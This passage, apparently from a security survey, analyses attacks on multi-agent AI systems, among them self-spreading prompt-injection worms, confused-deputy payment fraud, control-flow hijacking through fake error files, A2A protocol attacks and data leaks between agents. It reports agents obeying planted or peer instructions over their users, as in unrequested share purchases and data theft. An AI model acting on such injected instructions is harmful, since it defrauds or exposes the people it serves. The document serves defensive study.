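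A spreading attack can do damage without stealing anything. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction that makes an agent repeat itself endlessly and pass the instruction to its neighbours. The instruction looks harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop it. In the invoice system, suppliers would go unpaid while the manufacturer paid for useless model output.

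The researchers tested CORBA on two open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four models from OpenAI and Google. In groups of ten agents that could all read each other's messages, CORBA blocked between 30% and 92% of the agents, depending on the model and framework. A simpler injected instruction blocked between 31% and 64%, and blocked slightly more agents than CORBA on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

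In a star network, where agents connect through a central hub, the CORBA attack blocked 92% to 98% of the agents and peaked after about four turns, compared with 78% to 88% and about six turns in a chain. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a hub shortens the route between agents regardless of the model they run on.

### A worm on a widely used agent platform

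In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers to operate an agent, with more than 40,000 active installations. Each time it starts, OpenClaw loads a set of text files into the model's input, including one with the agent's operating rules, without checking who wrote them.

The worm exploits this in three stages. An infected agent persuades another agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own rules file. When that agent next starts, it carries out the attacker's task, such as collecting details about the computer. From then on, it also adds the instructions to its ordinary messages in shared chats, where other agents read them.

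The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models, and the whole cycle succeeded in 63% of them. It succeeded in 51% of the trials that used an attacker's web page, 55% of those that used a direct message, and 82% of those that used a recommendation for a malicious add-on from the platform's public marketplace.

| Model | Instructions saved | Attacker's task ran | Infection passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
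| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 passed on the infection more often than it carried out the attacker's task. When the researchers restricted which commands agents could run, the attacker's task never ran, but agents still passed on the infection in 70% of trials. An agent can therefore infect others while showing no sign of harm itself, and a company that watches only for harmful actions would miss this spread.

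Zhang and colleagues also modeled how the infection would spread among 40,000 agents if each met five others per cycle of interaction. They calculated R by multiplying the rate in the last column by five, which gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. The share that passed on the infection would be a better measure of spread, and it gives Kimi-K2.5 an R of about 2.8.

In the projection, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected if owners clean 5% of the infected ones per cycle, and 37% to 58% if they clean half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a widespread infection, but under their equations it can if owners clean enough agents per cycle. With five contacts, the infection would die out if owners cleaned more than two thirds of the infected Kimi-K2.5 agents per cycle, or more than 81% of the Minimax-M2.5 agents. Most owners probably couldn't act that fast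 without automation.

An adapted version of the worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform. It succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, but the adapted version passed the scan every time.

### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

None of these studies documents a self-spreading attack between agents outside a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues used the real OpenClaw software, but only on isolated private networks. They started the first infection themselves and gave the worm up to three attempts per victim. The chat had no other conversations, and no people were watching. They expect a worm outside the laboratory to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step.

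Chu's survey lists three "production incidents", one of which is a compromised agent that spreads malicious intent through a company's whole system. But the survey describes this as something that can happen and gives no date, company or victim. It also cites two real cases, an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic and a flaw in a browser extension, as evidence of attacks on agents' tools and on the products around them. It doesn't present either as a case of one agent infecting another.

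### What slows the spread?

Instructions weaken as agents rewrite them. When AgentWorm spread as a direct message, each agent had to reproduce the text, and after several copies an order from a coordinator had turned into a suggestion from a peer. The average chain of infections was 3.0 agents long, out of a maximum of five, and 74% of hand-offs succeeded. When it spread through the malicious add-on, each agent only had to recommend the same package, so the average chain was 4.8 agents long and 96% of hand-offs succeeded.

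Attackers can also adapt by writing instructions that survive summarising. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a method for generating such instructions and for finding the files through which they can enter different platforms. A false fact can survive summarising without this method. Any good summary of the Norden invoice will keep the account number, because the payment agent needs it.

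Using different models can also slow an attack, especially one tailored to a single model. Gu and colleagues gave all their agents the same model, so their million infections are weak evidence about mixed systems. But AgentWorm worked on five models from different developers. If half the agents ran on Minimax-M2.5 and half on Kimi-K2.5, the average success rate would be 62%, and with five contacts R would still be about 3.1.

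A more resistant model lowers p, but repeated attempts can reduce that advantage. Attacks on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 22% of the time on the first attempt and 40% of the time within three attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose rates could be quite different.

A more capable model can also be better at spreading an attack. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-3.5 was harder to infect with a self-copying attack than GPT-4o, because it was worse at following the attacker's instructions. When the attack failed on GPT-4o, the model had usually ignored it (66% of failures). GPT-3.5 ignored it in only 9% of failures and more often got confused or copied it incompletely. Lee and Tiwari therefore argue that tests should also measure what a model does once an attack has succeeded.

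Labelling messages with the name of the sending agent cut the attacks' success by only 5% on its own. Combining the labels with a special symbol that marked text from other agents stopped every attack tested. But those attacks were written by hand, and a small change to the text had got past the symbol alone in 76% of cases.

### Why removing the source may not be enough

Deleting the poisoned e-mail doesn't delete what the agents wrote after reading it. The false account number may still be in the case file, the supplier database, the reporting agent's summaries and the accountant's inbox. If the manufacturer resets the orchestrator, the orchestrator can pick up the number again when it next reads the case file. The branching model leaves this out because it assumes that an isolated agent can do no further harm.

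Infected agents may not remove the attacker's instructions on their own either. In a separate AgentWorm test, Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each. All 90 still had the instructions in their rules files at the end, and they carried them out again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how they had been infected.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that attacks become much harder to undo once shared memory is involved. One reason is that later notes may contain none of the original text. A payment agent that read the mail reader's remark might write "Norden Tools account verified", and a search for the hidden instruction or the attacker's account number wouldn't find that sentence. Yang and colleagues note that the design of the memory determines whether a company can trace and repair such derived information. If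 the case file doesn't record each note's source, the manufacturer may have to recheck every note written since the e-mail arrived.

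## Whose permissions apply when one agent asks another to act?

When one agent asks another to act, the second agent usually uses its own permissions or those of the user who started the task. Neither set of permissions shows that the request came from someone entitled to make it. In the invoice system, for example, the request may have originated in a stranger's e-mail.

### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

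Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party is allowed what it requests. When the orchestrator requests a payment to Norden Tools, the payment agent's software can check a digital signature to confirm that the orchestrator sent the message, then check that a rule allows the orchestrator to request payments. Both checks cover only the immediate sender, not the e-mail that prompted the orchestrator.

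A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its permissions by someone who lacks them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) takes the term from a 1988 paper by Hardy. In Hardy's case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't need a stolen password because the compiler's own access was valid.

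### A payment that nobody authorised

The doctored Norden invoice can turn all the manufacturer's agents into confused deputies, even if each agent checks its sender and its own rules before acting.

| Step | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mail reader reports a new account number | May the mail reader report invoice details? | Yes |
| The orchestrator requests a change to the supplier record | May the orchestrator request changes? | Yes |
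| The supplier-record agent changes the record and confirms a match | May this agent edit the database? | Yes |
| The orchestrator requests the payment | May the orchestrator request payments? | Yes |
| The payment agent instructs the bank | May this agent make transfers? | Yes |

Every request passes its permission check, but nobody at the manufacturer decided to send money to the new account. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure. The new account number's origin is lost in the first step, when the mail reader reports the number without mentioning that its only source is an unverified e-mail.

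Changing whose permissions apply doesn't fully solve the problem. If the payment agent uses its own permissions, an attacker who influences it can reach everything the agent can. If it uses the orchestrator's, it can't pay anyone, because the orchestrator has no access to the bank. An employee's permissions would be a sensible limit, but no employee starts the task when an invoice arrives overnight.

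### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues showed that a file or web page can change a system's control flow, the order in which its agents and tools act, even when no single agent breaks its rules. In their simplest attack, the user asks the system to read a file, and the orchestrator passes the job to an agent that reads files. The file begins with a fake error message saying that the reader lacks permission and has to run the file as a program to view it. The file agent reports this error, and the orchestrator responds as it would to a real one, by sending the file to the agent that runs code. That agent starts a program that gives the attacker control of the computer.

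The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with two models from OpenAI and two from Google. They ran each variant of the attack ten times. The table covers a version in which a web page causes the system to download the malicious file.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
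|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% per orchestrator. This range may understate how often the attack succeeds, because their averages for AutoGen are 58% to 64%, while simple means of the rates above would be 67% to 77%. AutoGen's average fell to between 19% and 22% when one web page contained both the fake error and the malicious code.

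The two OpenAI models usually refused to run malicious code when a user asked directly, while the two Gemini models never refused. GPT-4o refused 72% of these direct requests and never carried one out, but it ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the hijacking trials. A refusal by one agent stops an attack only if the orchestrator treats it as final. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but the file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

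Triedman and colleagues regard this as a new class of attack because three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Under a broad definition, though, a fake error message in a file is still prompt injection. The experiment shows that having separate agents read files and run code didn't stop the attack. It doesn't show whether the separation made the attack easier, because no baseline used one agent that could do both.

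### Can agents be safe individually and unsafe together?

Later tests made the attacker's job harder. In one, CFH-Hard, Yang and colleagues show how outside content can pass through trusted agents to an agent that writes code or sends e-mail, even though every hand-off looks valid. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* makes the attack harder still by protecting each agent with CaMeL, a defence designed to stop outside content from changing an agent's plan.

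CaMeL splits an agent between two models. A planning model receives the user's instruction and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent will use and under what conditions. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. A sentence hidden in a document can affect a summary or the choice between options already in the program, but it can't add an action.

The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside e-mail address. The first two agents followed their original plans, but the orchestrator then included both the summary and the planted instruction in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's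 planning model treated the whole message as a trusted instruction from its user, so it added the e-mail to its plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this weakness "boundary laundering" and proves that it is general to systems in which agents form a hierarchy and call each other as tools. The proof assumes that users can ask any agent to call its tools and pass the results on. An agent with a tool that returns untrusted data can put that data into an instruction to an agent below it. If there is only an agent above it, it can return the data to that agent, which can send it back in a second instruction. Either way, untrusted text can shape a plan even though each agent meets its own security standard.

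In a larger test, the researchers ran 949 attack cases for each model and level of protection.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks. The remaining success rates work out to about nine attacks, all by boundary laundering. Even without CaMeL, the newer models resisted attacks far better than the older ones, although the paper warns that stronger, targeted attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Flash Lite's low attack success rate probably reflects limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the normal tasks.

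The last column shows the paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, which splits every request to another agent into two channels, one for the instruction, which can't contain anything that came from a tool, and one for data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the rate of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points.

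This would keep a hidden sentence in the Norden invoice from giving the payment agent new instructions. It wouldn't by itself prevent the wrong payment, because a false account number can still pass through as data into a transfer that was already planned. CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as a ban on paying accounts that appear only in e-mails, but the researchers tested it without such rules.

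### Weaknesses at each stage of the Agent2Agent protocol

When agents belong to different companies, an attacker can also enter the system as an agent. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on A2A's official sample software, which they adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent passed users' requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column shows the attacks' success rates after the researchers added NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for filtering inputs and outputs.

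| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Agent Card spoofing | Publishes a near-copy of a trusted agent's card | 82–83% | – |
| Admission | Capability cloaking | Registers an agent whose card leaves out some of its functions | 100% | – |
| Task management | Cycle overflow | Makes subtasks wait for each other in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
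| Task management | Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks that need more input and never supplies it | 100% | 85–91% |
| Execution | Agent-side request forgery | Sends a file link that points to an internal system | 100% | 23–48% |
| Execution | Script injection | Returns a document containing code for the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

The request forgery is a clear case of a confused deputy. A user who can't reach an internal system sends the host a link to it. The host forwards the link to the remote agent, which opens it with its own access and returns the contents. Li and colleagues recommend instructing the host to reject internal addresses. Blocking these addresses in the network would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on a model following its prompt.

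The perfect scores depend on how each test defined success. Script injection counted as a success when a test string reached the client agent, whether or not any browser ran it. Cloaking counted when the system failed to notice the hidden functions, but it also cut the finance system's score on normal tasks from 0.962 to 0.749. In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the real card from among eleven. Random guessing would have failed 91% of the time and the models failed 82% of the time, so they could barely tell the cards apart.

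The researchers used sample software from 2025, before A2A reached version 1.0, so the results show how little protection the samples included but can't predict how often a hardened system would fail. Three of the attack patterns also succeeded in every trial on LangGraph, a framework with a different design, so the problem isn't limited to A2A.

### ServiceNow: a low-level user borrows an administrator's access

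ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its family of AI agents. The security company AppOmni found that an employee with few permissions could use these agents to read records he was not allowed to see.

The attack relied on agents' ability to find and recruit each other. This requires a model that supports discovery and agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. All three conditions held by default, and AppOmni says most users and even administrators don't know about the components that pass work between agents.

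AppOmni's researcher created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket and hid instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so itself. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the attacker's ticket. That agent recruited a second one, which could read and change records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or e-mailed the contents of records to an outside address.

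By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. This made the attack possible, because the attacker's instructions ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task. Limiting the agents to actions that both the administrator and the attacker were allowed to take would have stopped it. But the same kind of limit would also block every supplier payment at the manufacturer, since no supplier may move money from the manufacturer's account.

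ServiceNow updated its documentation and told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. Aaron Costello, the researcher, told The Hacker News (2025) that what he found "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. The discovery settings alone weren't enough for the attacks, which worked only when tools could run without approval. AppOmni advises companies to require human approval for tools that change records or send e-mail, and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams.

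This was a demonstration, and AppOmni reports no real victims or success rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the risk, since its account of the attack promotes a product for monitoring Now Assist agents that AppOmni (2025) announced on 19 November 2025.

### Unit 42: the hired agent gives the orders

In A2A, the agent that receives a task can also send messages back. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 3 November 2025) reports that Unit 42, the research team of security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a malicious agent could exploit this. The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. It delegated requests for market news to a research assistant that the researchers had made malicious.

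In the first demonstration, the research assistant responded to a request for news by asking the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's replies revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements", and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. In both cases, the research assistant then delivered the news. A typical chat window would have shown the user only the final summary.

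Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. It found no flaw in A2A and hadn't seen the attack used outside its own tests, so the work led to advice instead of a patch. The post gives no success rates, and the second demonstration assumes that the attacker already knows which tools the victim has. Like AppOmni, Palo Alto Networks uses its post to promote products as defenses against the threat.

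The manufacturer would face the same risk if its bank ran the payment agent. The bank's agent can pause a task to ask for a missing purchase order number, so the orchestrator has to accept questions from it. A compromised payment agent could use the same kind of message to ask for the other suppliers' bank details.

### Five remedies and what each one stops

Most remedies build on existing standards. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), A2A uses OAuth 2.0, which lets a program obtain limited access without receiving the user's password. The program instead presents a token with each request. A2A also uses JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a compact format with a signature that reveals any later change.

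#### A separate identity for each agent

If the five invoice agents share one account, the bank can't tell the payment agent from the mail reader, and the company can't switch off one agent without switching off all five. Separate identities solve both problems and show in the logs which agent acted.

Between companies, signed Agent Cards can serve the same purpose. But *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) states only that the requesting agent "may" check the signature. The check also helps only if the company knows whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign a card in its own name. Unit 42 notes that somebody may have taken control of a trusted agent even if its card has the right signature.

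#### Credentials that expire quickly

A token that expires after ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than a permanent password. The short lifetime protects the manufacturer if, for example, an agent leaks its token into the case file. It does little against a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets an agent to use its own token and never needs to hold it. Unit 42's share purchase, for example, took place within a single live session.

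#### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

If the payment agent presents only its own token, the bank can't see who wanted the payment, but presenting only the employee's token would hide the agent's involvement. Token exchange fixes this by having the payment agent send both tokens to an authorisation server, which issues a new one naming the employee as the person represented and the payment agent as the party acting.

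The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for this exchange in 2020. Tokens can also list agents that acted earlier in the chain, but under the standard, the recipient may not use that list to decide on access. A bank that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a payment on the grounds that the mail reader appears in the list.

#### Permissions that can only narrow

Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. Suppose an employee may approve payments of up to €20,000 to any supplier. For the Norden invoice, the orchestrator would receive authority for one payment of up to €4,800 to Norden Tools, and the payment agent couldn't widen it. The orchestrator can't make payments itself, so the authority it passes on has to come from the employee or, for invoices that arrive overnight, from a standing company rule.

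Limiting each token to the requested task is the most useful of the five remedies against the attacks above. The user in the file attack wanted to read a document, so a token that allowed only reading would have blocked the malicious program. Similarly, a token for categorising one ticket would have blocked access to the confidential one, and a token for reading market news would have blocked the share purchase.

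These examples assume that the company sets the limits before an agent reads untrusted text. If the orchestrator can request new permissions after reading the fake error message, it may request permission to run code. CaMeL fixes the plan in advance for the same reason.

#### Revocation

A company that discovers an attack needs to cancel the compromised agent's tokens and every token derived from them. This is difficult with signed tokens, because a recipient can verify them without contacting the issuer. Unless the recipient also checks a list of cancelled tokens, it will accept them until they expire. Cancelling tokens also doesn't reverse a completed transfer or remove the false account number from the supplier database.

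### What can't a valid token show?

A valid token can show that the payment agent may pay Norden Tools €4,800 on behalf of a named employee, but not that the account in the supplier database belongs to Norden Tools. If an attacker has changed the record, the money will go to the attacker even if all five remedies work as designed. Narrow permissions stop an attacker who needs a different kind of action from the one the user requested, but this attacker only needs the requested payment to go to another account.

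Yang and colleagues cite Agentic JWT and SentinelAgent as early work on delegation through several agents. Agentic JWT ties authorisation tokens to the user's intent. Yang and colleagues list two problems as still unsolved: preserving a request's intent, scope and origin when agents rephrase it, and withdrawing authority that has already spread.

Signatures are less help when an agent rephrases a request. Suppose an employee writes "pay the Norden invoice if everything looks right", and the orchestrator turns this into an amount, a supplier and an account number. A signature can prove that nobody altered those fields afterwards, but whether they match what the employee wanted depends on what "looks right" meant and on what the orchestrator had read before filling them in.

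*Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han, 2026), a proposed set of security tests, also treats permission and intent separately. It lists one test for confused deputies and another for whether an operation is consistent with the user's intent. It is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, a proposal submitted to the IETF and not a standard.

Unit 42 suggests comparing each instruction from a remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if they diverge. This could catch an instruction to buy shares when the user asked for news. It would be much less likely to catch a changed account number, because the user did ask for a payment to Norden Tools.

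Unit 42 recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. But if the notification only reads "Pay Norden Tools €4,800?", the employee will probably approve the fraudulent payment. It should also show the account number, when that number last changed, and that the change came from an e-mail. The software has to take these details from the company's records, not from an agent's summary.

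## What can agents leak or coordinate without the final output showing it?

The final output shows what the last agent wrote, but very little of the messages the agents sent each other. Suppose the orchestrator asks the payment agent to pay Norden Tools and includes the whole supplier record in its request, with a confidential discount and a contact's private phone number. The reporting agent then tells the managers only that the company paid €4,800. Its summary doesn't show that the discount and phone number are now in the payment agent's messages, and in the bank's logs if the bank runs that agent. The summary also doesn't show whether the agents that approved the payment decided independently.

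### How much leaks between agents?

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compares leaks in final outputs with leaks inside the system. Its 1,000 tasks cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. The typical task came with 29 sensitive fields but needed only three, and a run counted as a leak if it exposed a field the task didn't need. The researchers ran the tasks on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

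| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Single agent: final output | 43.2% |
| Two agents: final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents: messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents: shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents: any of the three | 68.9% |

The pairs leaked less in their final outputs than the single agents did, but more overall. In 41.7% of all runs, the pair's messages or memory leaked but its final output did not. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, checking only the final output would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9). The paper's abstract gives the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that is the share of all runs.

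Agents also put unneeded sensitive data into tool inputs. In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, they did so in 62% to 86% of tasks. This can be more serious than leaking data in a message, because another company may run the tool.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing inside the system as a leak, whether or not an unauthorised person ever sees the data, and most of these leaks are not data breaches. For single agents, they checked only the final output, although tool calls and logs can leak too. The rise from 43.2% to 68.9% therefore comes partly from checking more places.

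The rates also vary a lot with the set-up. In a separate test of four frameworks without any attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The attacks in the main experiment can't explain the difference, although the paper says they do, because that experiment's attack-free runs still leaked through messages 69.3% of the time. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

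A filter on the final output does not reduce internal leaks. In one test, such a filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. A prototype that instead filtered messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### Does it matter which agent receives the data?

A payment agent needs a supplier's account number, but an agent that schedules deliveries doesn't. So in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) recorded every recipient of each piece of protected information. They ran 485 scenarios with no attacker, using systems of two to ten agents arranged as stars, hierarchies or peer-to-peer networks.

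The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across topologies. But the rate of disclosure to added agents reached as much as 52.2% in the larger systems, compared with 0% by definition in the two-agent system, which had no added agents. The study treats every added agent as unauthorised, while a real company might give some of them access. Leakage differed 150-fold between frameworks with the same topology, so a diagram of the agents is a poor guide to how much they will leak.

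Filters block far fewer authorised disclosures when they check the recipient's rights. A filter that removed all the sensitive data it detected left 28.3% of leaks in place and preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. One that checked the recipient's rights first left 29.25% of leaks in place but preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures. Nearly all of its remaining leaks happened because the detector missed the sensitive data.

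### Stealing data through the orchestrator

In the two studies above, most of the data stayed inside the system. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could get data out despite access controls. Their orchestrator directed a database agent and a notification agent that sent e-mails. The database had a public table and a private table with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users with the right privileges.

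The attacker lacked those privileges but could plant text in the public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and passed the attacker's request to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then had the notification agent e-mail the numbers out. As in the ServiceNow attack, the planted instructions were carried out with a privileged user's access, so the access control didn't stop them.

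The researchers ran 3,000 trials per model, using ten attacks in two versions. The table shows the average number of user questions per theft across three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
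| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Even a low rate of theft can matter in a busy system. Naik and colleagues calculate that one theft per 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days, assuming each person asks one question a day and every question brings up the planted text.

A strong orchestrator didn't make up for weak agents below it. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, one theft took only 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had rephrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator no longer recognised it as an attack.

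Another test compared the database agent alone with the same agent under an orchestrator. Here the attacker's goal was to copy the private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, each theft took 167 to 250 questions without the orchestrator and 42 to 63 with it. Sonnet 4 never copied the data alone but sometimes did under an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack, so the orchestrator's effect depends on the model.

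With an attack planted in the database, the main system still answered the user's question correctly in 62% to 95% of runs. The paper doesn't report how many thefts happened in runs with a correct answer, but a user can't take a correct answer as a sign that nothing else happened.

### Two permitted answers that reveal a secret

Some secrets leak without appearing in any message. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer may ask about deliveries and payments but may not see negotiated prices. He learns from the supplier-record agent that Norden Tools delivered 400 drill bits, and from the reporting agent that the company paid €4,800 for them. He divides the payment by the quantity and gets the secret price, €12 per drill bit. Both answers were permitted, and neither agent had information about what he had asked the other.

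In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested what they call compositional privacy leakage in 119 scenarios. They divided data among several agents so that no single agent held the secret, and a questioning agent then tried to piece it together from their answers. They gave the questioner a correct plan, so the results are close to the most that such an attacker could learn. They also tested harmless requests that required combining answers in the same way, since agents that refuse everything would be safe but useless.

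The researchers compared several defences. With plain reasoning, each agent thought step by step before it answered. With intent modelling, it also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted to find out. With the shared vote, the agents pooled their records of past questions and answers, and any agent could block a question by voting against answering it.

| Model | Defence | Secrets protected | Harmless requests completed |
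|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Intent modelling | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Intent modelling | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Intent modelling | 94.2% | 61.6% |
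| GPT-5 | Shared vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

Plain reasoning may have given Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro no protection. Patil and colleagues count a secret as protected whenever the questioner fails to work it out, even if the questioner just made a mistake. With Qwen3-32B, 31.1% of the attempts to learn a secret failed, but so did 31.1% of the harmless requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rates were 34.1%.

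The shared vote protected most secrets without reducing the number of harmless requests completed. But the pooled record puts the pieces of each secret in one place, where a compromised agent could read them together.

A chain of agents can reveal significantly more sensitive data than the limits on each agent suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows this for chains in which each agent's output may reveal only a limited amount about that agent's own sensitive data. A survey of privacy in agents, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), describes this kind of leak, composition, as the one that step-by-step controls address least.

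### When is agreement worth something?

A company may have three agents check the same account number and feel reassured when they agree. Suppose each agent calls 90% of genuine accounts genuine, but also 10% of false ones. One "genuine" verdict multiplies the odds that the account is genuine by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Three independent "genuine" verdicts multiply them by 9³, or 729. If two of the agents repeat the third, the odds rise only ninefold. Starting from even odds, the probability that the account is genuine is 99.9% if the verdicts are independent and 90% if two are copies.

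Agents lose this independence when they share a model or a source (as with the shared errors described earlier) or when one attacker controls several of them. In either case, the final output might show only that three out of three agents approved.

### Why the one-third rule is a poor fit

Computer scientists have long studied how many unreliable members a group can tolerate. In the classical Byzantine problem, a faulty member can behave in any way, including telling different members different things. With unsigned messages, the honest members are guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all members are faulty:

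f < n/3

Here f is the number of faulty members and n is the size of the group. A group of four can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two. Yang and colleagues give an example in which three of seven agents are malicious, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Three agents can't reliably agree if even one of them sends false or conflicting messages. Suppose the mail reader tells the payment agent to pay, but the orchestrator reports that the mail reader's instruction was to wait. The payment agent can't tell whether the mail reader sent two different instructions or the orchestrator sent a false report.

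By this rule, the five invoice agents could tolerate one faulty agent. But the rule assumes a known set of members, and some agents can create others during a task. It also requires that fewer than a third of the agents be faulty, which is hard for a company to be confident of if all five run on the same model.

The rule also assumes that honest members follow the procedure whatever they hear, but a language-model agent can be talked out of a correct view. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. The share of votes for the truth was 50.6 percentage points lower when one key agent was deceptive than when it was honest, even though another well-informed agent gave the same truthful testimony in both conditions. Discussion made true majorities 10.8 points more common when the key agent was honest, but when it was deceptive, discussion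 mostly turned uncertainty into false majorities, which became 15.8 points more common.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that agents agree, so it doesn't protect honest agents that all rely on the same false record from agreeing on something false.

### Can true statements mislead a group?

An attacker can sometimes mislead an agent using only true statements. Suppose one note in the case file records that Norden Tools is changing banks, and another records that an e-mail with a new account number has arrived. Both notes can be true even if a thief sent the e-mail. An agent that connects them may conclude that the new account belongs to Norden Tools, which neither note states.

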